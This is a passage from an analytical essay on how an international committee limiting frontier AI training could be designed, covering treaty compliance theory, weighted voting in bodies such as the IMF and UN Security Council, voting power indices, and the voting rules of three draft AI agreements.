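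If 193 countries all showed restraint, each would be 569 better off, but the agreement stops at four members. Large agreements can hold when each country's restraint is worth very little to the others, because then almost every country has to take part before any of them benefits. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) similarly finds that three countries are already too many for some problems, and that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among 200 or so only when the gains are small. In one numerical example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, full cooperation can hold among as many as 67 countries.

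This is moderately good news for limits on frontier AI, because the restraint has to come mainly from the United States and China. If either resumed training, the other would have little reason to continue its pause. The same incentive kept the four countries in the example together.

Punishment by all the other states is less promising. If 191 states promise to sanction a great power that breaks the rules, each will prefer that the others bear the cost. Like the agreement among five, the promise lets any member leave and still enjoy the result.

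### Whether institutions add anything to power

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the committee is irrelevant, because whether the United States and China restrain each other depends only on whether they want to. John Mearsheimer, the best-known realist in the debate, takes a similar position. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that the strongest states create and shape them to keep or increase their own share. In his account, other states punish an aggressor only if doing so serves their own interests.

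Mearsheimer gives two reasons why cooperation between states is hard. States fear that others will cheat, above all in military matters, where cheating can quickly bring a decisive advantage. They also care about relative gains, so a government may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. He accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements because the deals roughly reflected the balance of power and dealt with the fear of cheating.

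Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied on behalf of the school he had attacked. They accepted that states are self-interested, that nobody stands above them to enforce agreements, and that power shapes institutions. But they argued that institutions still have an effect of their own. It would be strange for governments to spend money and prestige on institutions that changed nothing. Institutions supply information about who is cheating and make promises more credible. They also tie issues together, so that a state that cheats on one agreement loses something under another.

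Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might fall apart without the Soviet threat. Keohane and Martin could point out that it was preparing to expand instead, and it grew from 16 members at the time to 32 in 2024. A realist can answer that the United States still wanted a military position in Europe and that the threat from Russia came back. NATO's survival is therefore stronger evidence against Mearsheimer's prediction than against realism.

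Their evidence from the Falklands War of 1982 bears more directly on who will punish. Britain wanted its European partners to keep up economic sanctions against Argentina, even though they lost trade by doing so. Lisa Martin found that the European Community's budget talks helped, because the partners could link the sanctions to Britain's contributions. Outside the Community, Britain got significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and the American support came only after fighting had begun. Membership of a shared institution had made it easier for the partners to punish Argentina, or harder for them to refuse. But Argentina was not a great power, and could retaliate much less than the United States or China could.

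The two sides are closer on AI than the tone of their exchange suggests. Keohane and Martin grant that institutions will not matter when only two states exist and their interests conflict completely. They also say relative gains matter more when there are few major actors and when attack is easier than defence. Frontier AI has two major actors, and nobody yet knows whether it favours attack. But the interests of the United States and China don't conflict completely if both fear losing control of their own systems. That leaves some room for an institution, though probably less than in trade.

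### Why states keep most treaties

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes dispute an earlier step in the argument for power-weighting. They think states usually comply with treaties without calculating whether to. Governments have little time for analysis, and following an existing rule takes less effort than reopening the question every month. The ministries that negotiated a treaty have already fitted it to their interests, and the officials who wrote it often have to carry it out. Most officials also think they ought to obey the law. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes think deliberate cheating is the less common cause.

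They also argue that a treaty changes what an act means to other states. Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a proportionate military or diplomatic response. With it, the same system would have breached a solemn promise and might have ended cooperation on other subjects for years. In the condition for obedience, signing therefore raises pD, V and R. However, a state can sometimes avoid these consequences by leaving lawfully. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

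Downs and colleagues replied that high compliance may show only that states sign easy treaties. They compared these states to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals and still make few mistakes. That wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless if the orchestras had switched to simpler music. They measured a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

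They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreement cuts tariffs further, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer punishment. When future benefits lose 5% of their value each period, a tariff cut of 5% needs the threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

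The historical record fits this fairly well. The first American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Trade rules did become more demanding, but governments strengthened the punishment for breaking them at the same time. The old system let a country veto a ruling against itself until the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, removed that veto.

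The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are the later arms treaties, which made deep cuts without formal penalties. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system had made the cuts less of a sacrifice. This explanation fits the treaties of the early 1990s, but it fits less well for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. A better explanation is that a treaty needs no penalty clause if each side can respond to cheating by rearming. Dai, another political scientist, reads their work this way and credits the expectation of punishment with helping some American-Soviet agreements hold.

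An order to stop a frontier training run would require far more than a freeze on missiles that nobody was building. Habit and legal duty may be enough to get a great power to file reports, admit routine inspections or accept a limit well above its current plans. They are unlikely to secure a halt that costs tens of billions of dollars, and for that kind of order Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument.

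### Who has to be strong

Even so, it doesn't follow that the committee's members have to be strong. In the worked example, the same fifteen small states sat on the committee in both cases, and the United States obeyed in one of them because China backed the order. The weakest step in the argument for power-weighting is the one from "a strong state must punish defiance" to "a strong state must vote".

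A ruling from weak states can still be useful to strong ones. Suppose the European Union, Japan and China could each restrict trade with an American company that ignores a halt. Unless all three act, any that does loses 5, because the company finds other suppliers and Washington retaliates. If all three act, the company gives in and each gains 10. It is stable for all three to act or for none to, and they have to guess which will happen. Each should act if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that both others will. If the other two decide independently, each of them must be at least 58% likely to act.

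A ruling could raise expectations above that threshold, because all three would see it at the same moment and know that the others had seen it. Keohane and Martin say institutions can serve as "constructed focal points", which single out one of several possible outcomes for states to settle on. The committee could play this role without chips or warships, but the strong states would have to expect one another to act on its decisions.

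It is uncertain whether a random committee could earn that expectation. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states so often pressure others through an international organisation when they could do it directly. He argues that a neutral body, whose members have varied and representative views, gives foreign leaders and their publics information about what the powerful state intends and what will follow. If China accused an American laboratory of breaking a limit, Japan might suspect China of trying to hobble a competitor. The same finding from fifteen randomly chosen states would be harder to dismiss.

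Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize...*, an article on the use of force, gives a less encouraging account. He argues that governments and citizens who seek the Council's approval generally want political reassurance about the consequences of military action more than an independent judgement of whether it is right. The Council can give some reassurance because the states most able to cause trouble sit on it. Japan would learn very little about China's plans from a vote by Nauru, Chad and thirteen other states.

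All parties could provide part of that reassurance by promising in advance to cut off chips to a defiant state, and they could make the promise more believable by placing money with a neutral party. A great power would still have to join a treaty that exposed it to such rulings, and by Nash's arithmetic it would want enough in return to make up for the risk.

Coordination also works only among states willing to punish. If a committee orders one great power to halt training, the other has a reason to enforce the order because it would gain from the halt. If both powers wanted to keep training, a random committee would have nobody strong enough to enforce its order. A power-weighted committee would probably never give the order, because the United States and China would vote it down.

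## Ways to match seats and votes to power

Whether a power-weighted committee would vote down every order against its strongest members depends on how much weight it gives them. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring argument between governments over such weights, in which rich states demand more power because they pay more and poor states answer that all sovereign states are equal. The resulting compromises can give a strong state much more or much less influence than its share of the votes suggests.

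### Votes in proportion to money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and how much it can borrow. Quotas are measured in special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, and each member gets one vote for every 100,000 (about $135,000). The IMF also divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members, so that the smallest have some say.

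These basic votes matter a lot to a poor country and very little to a rich one. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, only about two thirds of them from its quota, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The United States has 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes. Japan is second with 6.14% of votes and China third with 6.08%, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). China's share is far below its 17% of world GDP because members have been slow to revise the quotas.

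Ordinary IMF decisions need half of the votes. The IMF (2016) lists exceptions, including 70% to set its lending charges and 85% to change quotas or sell gold. The United States can veto the 85% decisions because of its share of the votes. No article of the IMF's rules gives it that veto by name, and it would lose the veto if its share fell below 15%. China can block the same decisions only with partners who hold nearly 9% of the votes, such as Germany and France together.

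China used the same method in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 without the United States. China has roughly 26% of the votes there, enough to block the largest decisions, which need 75%. Both powers have also accepted weighted voting where neither of them leads. In ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, the European Union pays the most and has about 45% of the votes, while no other member has more than about 10%, as Forethought notes. However, many of ITER's important decisions need unanimity, so a member with a small share of the votes can still block them.

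### Vetoes by name

The UN Charter gives vetoes to named states. A substantive Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against it from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. According to Forethought, the five powers insisted on the veto, and smaller countries insisted on the high majority so that the five could not act without at least four of the elected members. Seven elected members can therefore block a resolution that all five powers support by withholding their votes.

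A veto given to named countries doesn't depend on their current strength. That makes it more reliable for its holders than the American veto in the IMF, and harder for everyone else to remove. But a veto can only block decisions, which is why the UN Security Council so often deadlocks. On an AI committee, giving each great power a veto would remove its main reason to stay out, but would also let it block any order against itself.

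Designers could try to narrow the veto. Under the UN Charter, a Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, though members have mostly ignored this rule. An AI committee could enforce the same principle and bar each government from voting on its own data centres. The United States could then veto only orders against other countries, and it would seldom want to protect a Chinese training run. The United States and China would probably both see little value in such a veto.

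### Seats for the most important states

Some organisations guarantee important states a seat but count every vote equally. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of them. The IAEA's statute calls for the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of nuclear materials, plus the most advanced member state from any region not represented among those ten. The conference of all member states elects the other 22. The United States and China always have seats, but each has one vote in 35 and no veto.

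Diplomats decide which state is most advanced, and not always on technical grounds. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the most advanced state in Africa in place of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear programme and an apartheid government.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel, elects its 36-member Council in three groups. Eleven seats go to states "of chief importance in air transport", twelve to states that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control, and thirteen to states from regions that would otherwise be unrepresented. All ICAO member states vote on all three groups, so an important state is a strong candidate but isn't guaranteed a seat. Russia ran in the first group in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and lost.

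The International Labour Organization (ILO) reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for states of chief industrial importance, including the United States, China and India. India was missing from the original list after the First World War. It protested, and the League of Nations gave it a place in 1922. In 1986 members adopted an amendment to abolish the reserved seats. But amendments need ratification by at least five of the ten states that hold those seats, and nearly forty years later this one had not taken effect.

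The Governing Body also has 14 members who represent employers and 14 who represent workers, and they vote independently of governments. An AI committee could seat developers in the same way. That would bring in the companies that own most of the compute, but it would also increase the risk that they capture the committee.

A reserved seat gives a great power information and a chance to argue, but it can still be outvoted. The United States and China have accepted this at the IAEA partly because little is at stake for them. Inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons don't build them, while the recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at the sites they offer. The IAEA's Board is therefore weak evidence that either power would accept one vote in 35 on a committee that could close its data centres.

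### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, usually one that treats states equally and one that gives large states more weight. To amend the IMF's founding treaty, three fifths of the members must agree, and they must hold 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* records that by January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted a reform of the IMF's board, well above both requirements. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the Union's population.

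In the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, a substantive decision of the 36-member Council needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any one of four chambers opposes it. One chamber consists of four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, so three of them can block a decision.

A 1994 agreement added the Authority's chambers largely to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries, and guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined, but the Senate still hasn't approved the treaty. Forethought's claim that the United States stayed out because the Authority lacks weighted voting is therefore doubtful. A large share of power can remove one objection to joining, but it won't satisfy a country that objects to the organisation's existence.

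For AI, a double majority might require agreement from most states and from states that together hold most of the world's compute. On the 2025 counts, the United States would have a veto, but China, with about 15% of compute, would have one only if the compute threshold rose above 85%. Like a second chamber, this rule would lead the committee to order fewer halts.

### Counting voting power

Researchers use indices of voting power to compare such rules. The Banzhaf index considers every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without that member's vote. Each member's index is the number of combinations in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

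The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures a member's voting power. If members join a proposal one at a time, the member whose arrival gives it enough votes to pass is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a proposal needs 51. The winning combinations are AB, AC and ABC. A is critical in all three, meaning each would lose without A's votes. B is critical only in AB, and C only in AC. A therefore accounts for three of the five times a member is critical, so the Banzhaf index gives A 60% of the voting power and B and C 20% each.

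The other index uses the six orders in which the three can join. In ABC, B's arrival passes the proposal, and in ACB, C's does. In the remaining four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), A is pivotal. A therefore has 67% of the power, and B and C have 17% each. On both measures, B's ten extra votes give it no more power than C.

Extra votes can also give one member all the voting power. If a member has 52% of the votes and a simple majority decides, that member determines every result, however the others vote. The founders of Intelsat, the satellite organisation set up in 1964, faced this problem because the United States began with 61% of the votes. They required important decisions to have another 12.5% behind them, which meant at least some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could find outside Europe.

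A small member can have votes but no power. In the European Economic Community of 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed twelve votes. The other five members' votes always added up to an even number, so they had either at least twelve or at most ten, and Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

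In the Security Council, an elected member is pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the members who came before and 6! for those who come after, out of 15! orders in all:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.19%

The ten elected members together have less than 2% of the voting power, which leaves each permanent member with about 19.6%. By this measure, a permanent member is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one. The Banzhaf index gives each permanent member 16.7% and each elected member 1.65%, a ratio of about ten to one. Both indices rank permanent members as more powerful, but their ratios differ tenfold because they are based on different assumptions about how coalitions form. Neither index is a measurement in the way that a vote count is.

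The threshold for passing a decision matters as much as the weights. The table applies the Banzhaf index to votes weighted by 2025 counts of AI compute, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, voting as one bloc.

| Votes needed | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50%, up to 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| More than 75%, up to 85% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
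| More than 85%, up to 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| More than 90% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At a threshold of 80%, the United States needs one partner, and the other states are as useful to it as China. At 88%, that partner must be China, and the other states lose all their power although their votes haven't changed. A Chinese negotiator should therefore care more about the threshold than about a few extra points of voting weight.

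### What the indices leave out

Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for the whole IMF. When decisions need half of the votes, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of votes. When they need 85%, it has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany each have.

In practice, the American veto is worth far more than the 2.91% figure suggests. The index treats all combinations of members as equally likely, and very few random combinations reach 85%. Most that do reach it only narrowly, so losing any large member would defeat them. Real proposals seldom come to a vote with such a narrow margin. Members with 94% of the votes backed the board reform, which would still have passed with about 88% if Japan had dropped out, but would have failed with less than 78% if the United States had.

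The same method can help choose a voting threshold. Petróczy found that members' voting power comes closest to their voting weights when decisions need 58% or 60% of the vote, depending on how one measures the gap. But the higher threshold would make agreement harder. At 58%, only 26% of possible combinations of members could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

Small changes in voting weights can also have unexpected effects on voting power. In 1980 research that Petróczy reviews, Dreyer and Schotter found that a change to the IMF's rules reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their voting power.

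Because the indices assume random coalitions, they leave out who agrees with whom. If two members always vote together, an index still counts the cases in which they split. The indices also leave out who drafts the proposals and what happens outside the vote. Payton (2010) points out that many organisations have formal voting rules but usually decide by consensus. The formal rule still matters there, because everyone can work out who would win a vote. At the Inter-American Development Bank, for example, staff have withdrawn loan proposals that would have lost. The indices also don't count foreign aid, which can buy votes, or a great power's ability to act alone, which can get it a better deal than its vote alone would.

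The British scientist Lionel Penrose, who devised the calculation behind the Banzhaf index in 1946, used it to derive a rule for weighting countries. If each of a country's n citizens votes as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one citizen decides a national vote is about 0.8/√n. In a country with four times as many people, each person has half the chance. To give citizens everywhere equal influence on a world body, each country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population. China would have twice the voting power of the United States because it has about four times as many people.

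The statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleagues found in 2004 that elections in large American and European constituencies were not nearly as close as they would be if people voted by tossing coins, as Penrose assumed. This supports weights closer to proportional to population. Square-root weights are still a popular compromise because they give large countries more say than small ones without letting them dominate.

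### What predicts the choice of rule

If strong states can insist on control, voting rules are likely to follow their contributions. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, tested this idea as one of a set of conjectures about how states design institutions. They expected more unequal contributions to lead to more unequal control. A contribution could be money, or behaviour the institution would fail without. States that contribute more will demand more say, and the others will grant it to keep them in. A limit on frontier AI would fail without American and Chinese restraint, so the conjecture predicts that both would get extra control however much they paid.

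The evidence for this conjecture is thin. Only one of the project's eight case studies addressed it, a study of the European Payments Union, which settled trade debts between European countries from 1950. The United States supplied the dollars and wanted firm control over European economic policies. It secured majority voting on the managing board, so that no single debtor could block a decision, and had further influence through its aid. But European governments limited the board's authority and kept a veto in the organisation above it. Koremenos and colleagues counted this as qualified support and warned against overstating their findings on control.

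American plans for an International Trade Organization in the 1940s fit the conjecture less well. According to Kaya (2015), the American designers at first preferred equal votes because they thought equality suited the organisation's purposes better. They proposed weighted votes like the IMF's when negotiations over balance-of-payments questions began to go against American priorities, then returned to equal votes once the draft met their main demands. The organisation never came into being, but the episode suggests that a great power cares less about having extra votes when the treaty's text already protects it.

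Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, identified 334 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found the original voting rules of 266. They sorted the rules into unanimity, equal votes with majority decisions, and weighted votes, then estimated how each organisation's subject and founding members affected the choice of rule.

Weighted voting was used mostly by organisations that dealt with money or commodities. An organisation that was a bank or fund was 76 percentage points more likely to use it, and one that regulated a commodity such as coffee or tin was 30 points more likely. Blake and Payton's explanation is that such bodies can't work without the largest lenders or producers. Having a major power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by only 8 points. Security organisations were 48 points more likely to require unanimity.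 The chance of unanimity fell from around 50% with about five founders to close to zero with more than 40, while the chance of majority voting with equal votes rose above 90%. The founders' average level of democracy made no clear difference.

The small effect of major powers probably understates how often they get special treatment. Blake and Payton coded the rule of each organisation's supreme body, usually the one in which every member sits. That leaves out smaller boards like the IAEA's, where founders often put the reserved seats. Their data also cover only what states chose, not whether those choices worked.

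An AI oversight committee would have features that point to different voting rules. It would deal with security, which points to unanimity. Much as a commodity organisation controls supply, it would ration compute, which two countries dominate, and that points to weighted votes. If it admitted every UN member, its size would point to equal votes. Blake and Payton also warn that under weighted voting, members with few votes have little reason to obey decisions they oppose. This risk would matter less for limits on frontier AI, because the members hardest to hold to those limits would have the most votes.

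### What an AI body could count

A committee that wanted weighted votes would have to choose what to count, and the choice would decide who led.

| Measure | Leading states | How a state could raise its share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States about 75%, China about 15% (2025 counts) | Build data centres or host foreign ones |
| AI spending | United States, then China | Relabel other spending as AI |
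| Chip supply | Taiwan, United States, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Subsidise factories |
| Population | India 18%, China 17%, United States 4% | Very little in the short run |

Compute comes closest to measuring what the committee would control, but allocating votes by compute would give states one more reason to build what the committee wants to limit. Governments would also disagree about which country should get the votes when an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia. If the host country gets them, small countries with cheap electricity gain influence over machines they don't control. Assigning them to the owner's country would raise the American share further.

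Tying duties to the same number that determines votes can discourage exaggeration. A larger IMF quota brings more votes but also requires a larger contribution. An AI committee could make each declared chip count towards a country's votes, fees and inspections. A government that overstated its compute would pay fees on chips it didn't have, and one that hid data centres would give up votes. This probably wouldn't stop a great power from running a secret project, which would be worth more to it than a slightly larger share of the votes.

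Spending is easier to manipulate. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China, but those figures leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. Contributions to the committee's budget would be easier to verify. Weighting votes by contributions would let rich countries buy votes openly, but the money would help pay for inspectors.

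Allocating seats and votes by chip supply would reward the states that could enforce an order by cutting off equipment. ICAO's seats for countries that provide air navigation facilities are a precedent. Taiwan is the obvious difficulty, because China would refuse to let it vote as a state and the United States would refuse to let China claim Taiwan's share.

Population is the hardest to inflate and the easiest to defend to the public, but it has the least to do with AI.

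Designers can also shrink the gaps between states in a measure of power before turning it into votes, for example by taking square roots. Suppose the United States has 75% of compute, China 15% and ten other states 1% each. If votes follow the square root of compute, the American share falls to 38%, China's rises to 17% and the ten others have 44% between them, so no state has a majority. But this rule rewards a country for spreading its compute among friendly states. If American companies moved a fifth of the compute in the United States to one of the ten, the two countries' combined voting weight would rise by about a fifth, even though their total compute stayed the same.

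The same country can have quite different voting weights in closely related bodies. The World Bank's *United States* page lists the American share of votes in the Bank's four main institutions as 16.05%, 9.56%, 17.00% and 14.81%. The institutions count different contributions and make different allowances for small members.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, consider all the main voting systems unsatisfactory and suggest quadratic voting, which avoids fixed weights. States buy votes on each question, paying the square of the number they want, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A state that cares intensely can outvote several that hardly care, but each additional vote costs more than the last. Posner and Sykes accept that the idea may be too unusual for governments to adopt soon. On an AI committee, it would also favour the richest states, which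 are the ones the committee would need to restrain.

An AI body would most likely combine several measures, as the IMF does. The IMF's current quota formula gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness to trade and finance 30%, the variability of a country's foreign earnings 15% and its reserves 5%. It then compresses the result slightly in favour of smaller members. The first version of this seemingly neutral formula was designed to produce quotas chosen in advance. Raymond Mikesell, the American economist who wrote it in 1943, later recalled that his superior at the US Treasury, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly which quotas the main Allied powers should get. Mikesell then tried different combinations of statistics until one produced them. If the United States and China ever agree on weighted votes for AI, they will probably settle their own shares first and then have a formula written to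 produce them.

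## Who decides in three draft AI agreements

Governments have not yet had to bargain over votes on an AI oversight committee, but researchers have drafted agreements that set rules for those votes. Three drafts from 2025 and early 2026 are detailed enough to show who could do what. Two would halt work towards superintelligence. The third would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, inside one international project. This section tests each draft against the same case, in which an American company is training a very large model, the US government wants it to continue, and other members want it stopped.

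### Fifteen equal votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would set up an agency with a technical staff, a Director-General and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats. A conference of all parties, each with one vote, would elect the other ten members to represent different regions for two-year terms.

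The council resembles the Security Council, but nobody has a veto. Each of the 15 members has one vote. Most decisions need a majority, which is eight votes, while appointing or dismissing the Director-General needs two thirds, which is ten. Ten members are also enough for a quorum. The ten elected members can therefore outvote the five permanent members whenever the ten agree. If the permanent members walk out, the meeting can go on unless they persuade an elected member to leave too.

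A change to the technical limits could pass with even fewer votes. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. If only the ten elected members took part, six votes would be enough.

In most cases, though, stopping a large American run would not require a vote, because the treaty already bans any run above 10^24 operations. The site with 100,000 chips that would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would pass 10^24 in about seven hours, so any frontier run would break the treaty on its first day. A government must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and the agency can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

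The council gets involved when a government ignores the ban. If the United States did so, another party would raise the matter, and the United States would have five days to explain itself. A majority of the council could then send inspectors, and the United States would have to let them in within 24 hours. It could still delay them somewhat, because the inspected state has to approve the individual inspectors. If the council found a violation, it could demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The United States could vote on its own case, but it would have only one of the 15 votes.

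The book's treaty gives council members equal votes, so the elected members could condemn the United States over the objections of all five permanent members. Enforcement would then depend on other states, because the agency has no forces and a call for sanctions leaves each government to decide for itself. Any party may take Protective Actions on credible evidence, even without a prior vote, and the council reviews them afterwards. Many states could do this to a small country, but perhaps only China and Russia could do it to the United States, and they would be unwise to rely on the clause that forbids the target from retaliating.

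Equal votes also create a risk for people who want the halt to last. If the technical staff proposed a higher limit, a bare majority of the council could approve it. A great power that can't veto the council's orders has good reason to buy members' votes, and the record of American aid to Security Council members suggests it could afford to.

A member can't easily change these rules later, since amending the voting procedure requires every party's acceptance. It can leave with 12 months' notice, but during those months it must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains a legitimate target for Protective Actions afterwards. On paper, this makes leaving far worse than it would be under an ordinary treaty, though if the United States were angry enough to leave, it would probably keep the chips.

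### A council of two

Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team published a reworked version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same training limits and much of the earlier wording but replaces the council. The new council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either can block a proposal. Each can also veto any decision of the technical body that replaces the agency.

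Their main reason is that no agreement can work without both countries, so the rules should reflect those countries' position. They also want a council that can act fast, and two governments can change a rule more quickly than fifteen. Because the two don't trust each other, each runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both. The American-Soviet missile treaties likewise left each side to check on the other.

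Other countries still matter to the plan. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They expect nearly all other states to join, attracted by access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions.

These states would have no vote, but they could report suspected violations, request inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council could invite some of them to its debates and show them secret information. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it, so the United States and China could change other parties' obligations without their consent. A state that objected could leave on the same harsh terms as in the book's treaty.

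The draft allows the council to add members through negotiation, in which a country's bargaining position would count. The Netherlands could presumably use its chip-making machines as leverage to ask for a seat. Taiwan would not be a party, but would accept inspections and declare itself bound, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, suggests a larger council is less likely, describing it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

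An American run above 10^24 operations would again be illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 could not start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, had approved it in writing, so China could block it by refusing to sign. Once the run had started, the technical body could order a pause, but the United States could veto the order.

An outright breach would be harder to deal with, because short-notice inspections require consensus, and a finding that a country has broken the agreement apparently does too. If the United States broke the agreement, it could block both an inspection and a finding against itself. China could still rely on its intelligence services, reports from whistleblowers, and its right to take Protective Actions without the council's permission. If it sabotaged an American data centre, the council would review the action, but China could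 block any finding against itself.

The agreement is thus almost purely self-enforcing, because the council can do little to either power beyond what the other would do anyway. The text adds a precise limit, a flow of information, and initial rules that neither power can change alone.

### What a deadlock leaves in force

Two voters without a tiebreaker will sometimes deadlock, as the critic of *AI 2040* complained. How much this matters depends on the default, the rule that applies when they fail to decide.

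Suppose Washington would vote to allow a given American run 90% of the time and Beijing 10% of the time, independently of each other. If the run may go ahead unless both vote to stop it, it is blocked 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). If it may go ahead only when both vote to allow it, it is blocked 91% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.1). The difference comes from the default, since the voters, their opinions and their vetoes are the same in both cases.

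A state can usually carry on with what it is doing until the Security Council agrees to stop it, so the veto protects the offender. Scher and colleagues prohibit most of what they want to prevent unless the parties agree to allow it. Their text already bans training above 10^24 operations, limits training to a list of approved methods, and requires any cluster larger than 16 high-end chips to be kept in a declared facility. Neither power can lift these restrictions alone. Shipments of AI chips also need the technical body's approval, which either power could veto.

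This partly answers the worry that a committee can never restrain great powers that hold vetoes on it. They have to agree to the restraint once, when they sign, and after that each can use its veto to hold the other to it.

The book's treaty relies less on defaults of this kind, because a majority can revise its limits. For reported runs between 10^22 and 10^24, its default even favours the developer, because a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes.

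Deadlock does more damage where the agreement needs new decisions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. Over five years that is a factor of 243, so a legal run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took 2.4 × 10^26. Runs just under 10^22, which nobody monitors, would match the smallest runs forbidden today in a little over four years.

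The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms. If such research continues despite the ban, somebody has to lower the limits. The Director-General can do so immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. A power whose secret research was going well would have reason to refuse.

Either power could also weaken the agreement without leaving it. The council chooses the Director-General and adopts the budget by consensus, so a government that rejected every candidate and budget could leave the technical body without a head or money. The bans would remain law, but it would be much harder to tell whether anyone was complying with them.

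The opposite danger is that a halt outlasts its purpose, because both powers must also agree to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) over several years, but they leave the details open. Suppose the United States decides that the conditions have been met, while China, which would be behind when the race resumed, says they have not. China can keep the limits in place for as long as it likes. The United States can then comply or withdraw, and if it withdraws, it is supposed to hand over its chips. Requiring both powers to agree makes the ban hard to break, but senators who foresaw this situation would be less willing to ratify the agreement.

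A data centre keeps training AI models until somebody turns it off, whatever the treaty prescribes by default. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, which would let each power shut down the other's chips, but do not include them in their draft agreement.

### A majority for the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, instead proposes that several governments build AGI together, so that no single country ends up controlling it. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's permission for any other run above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the two MIRI drafts.

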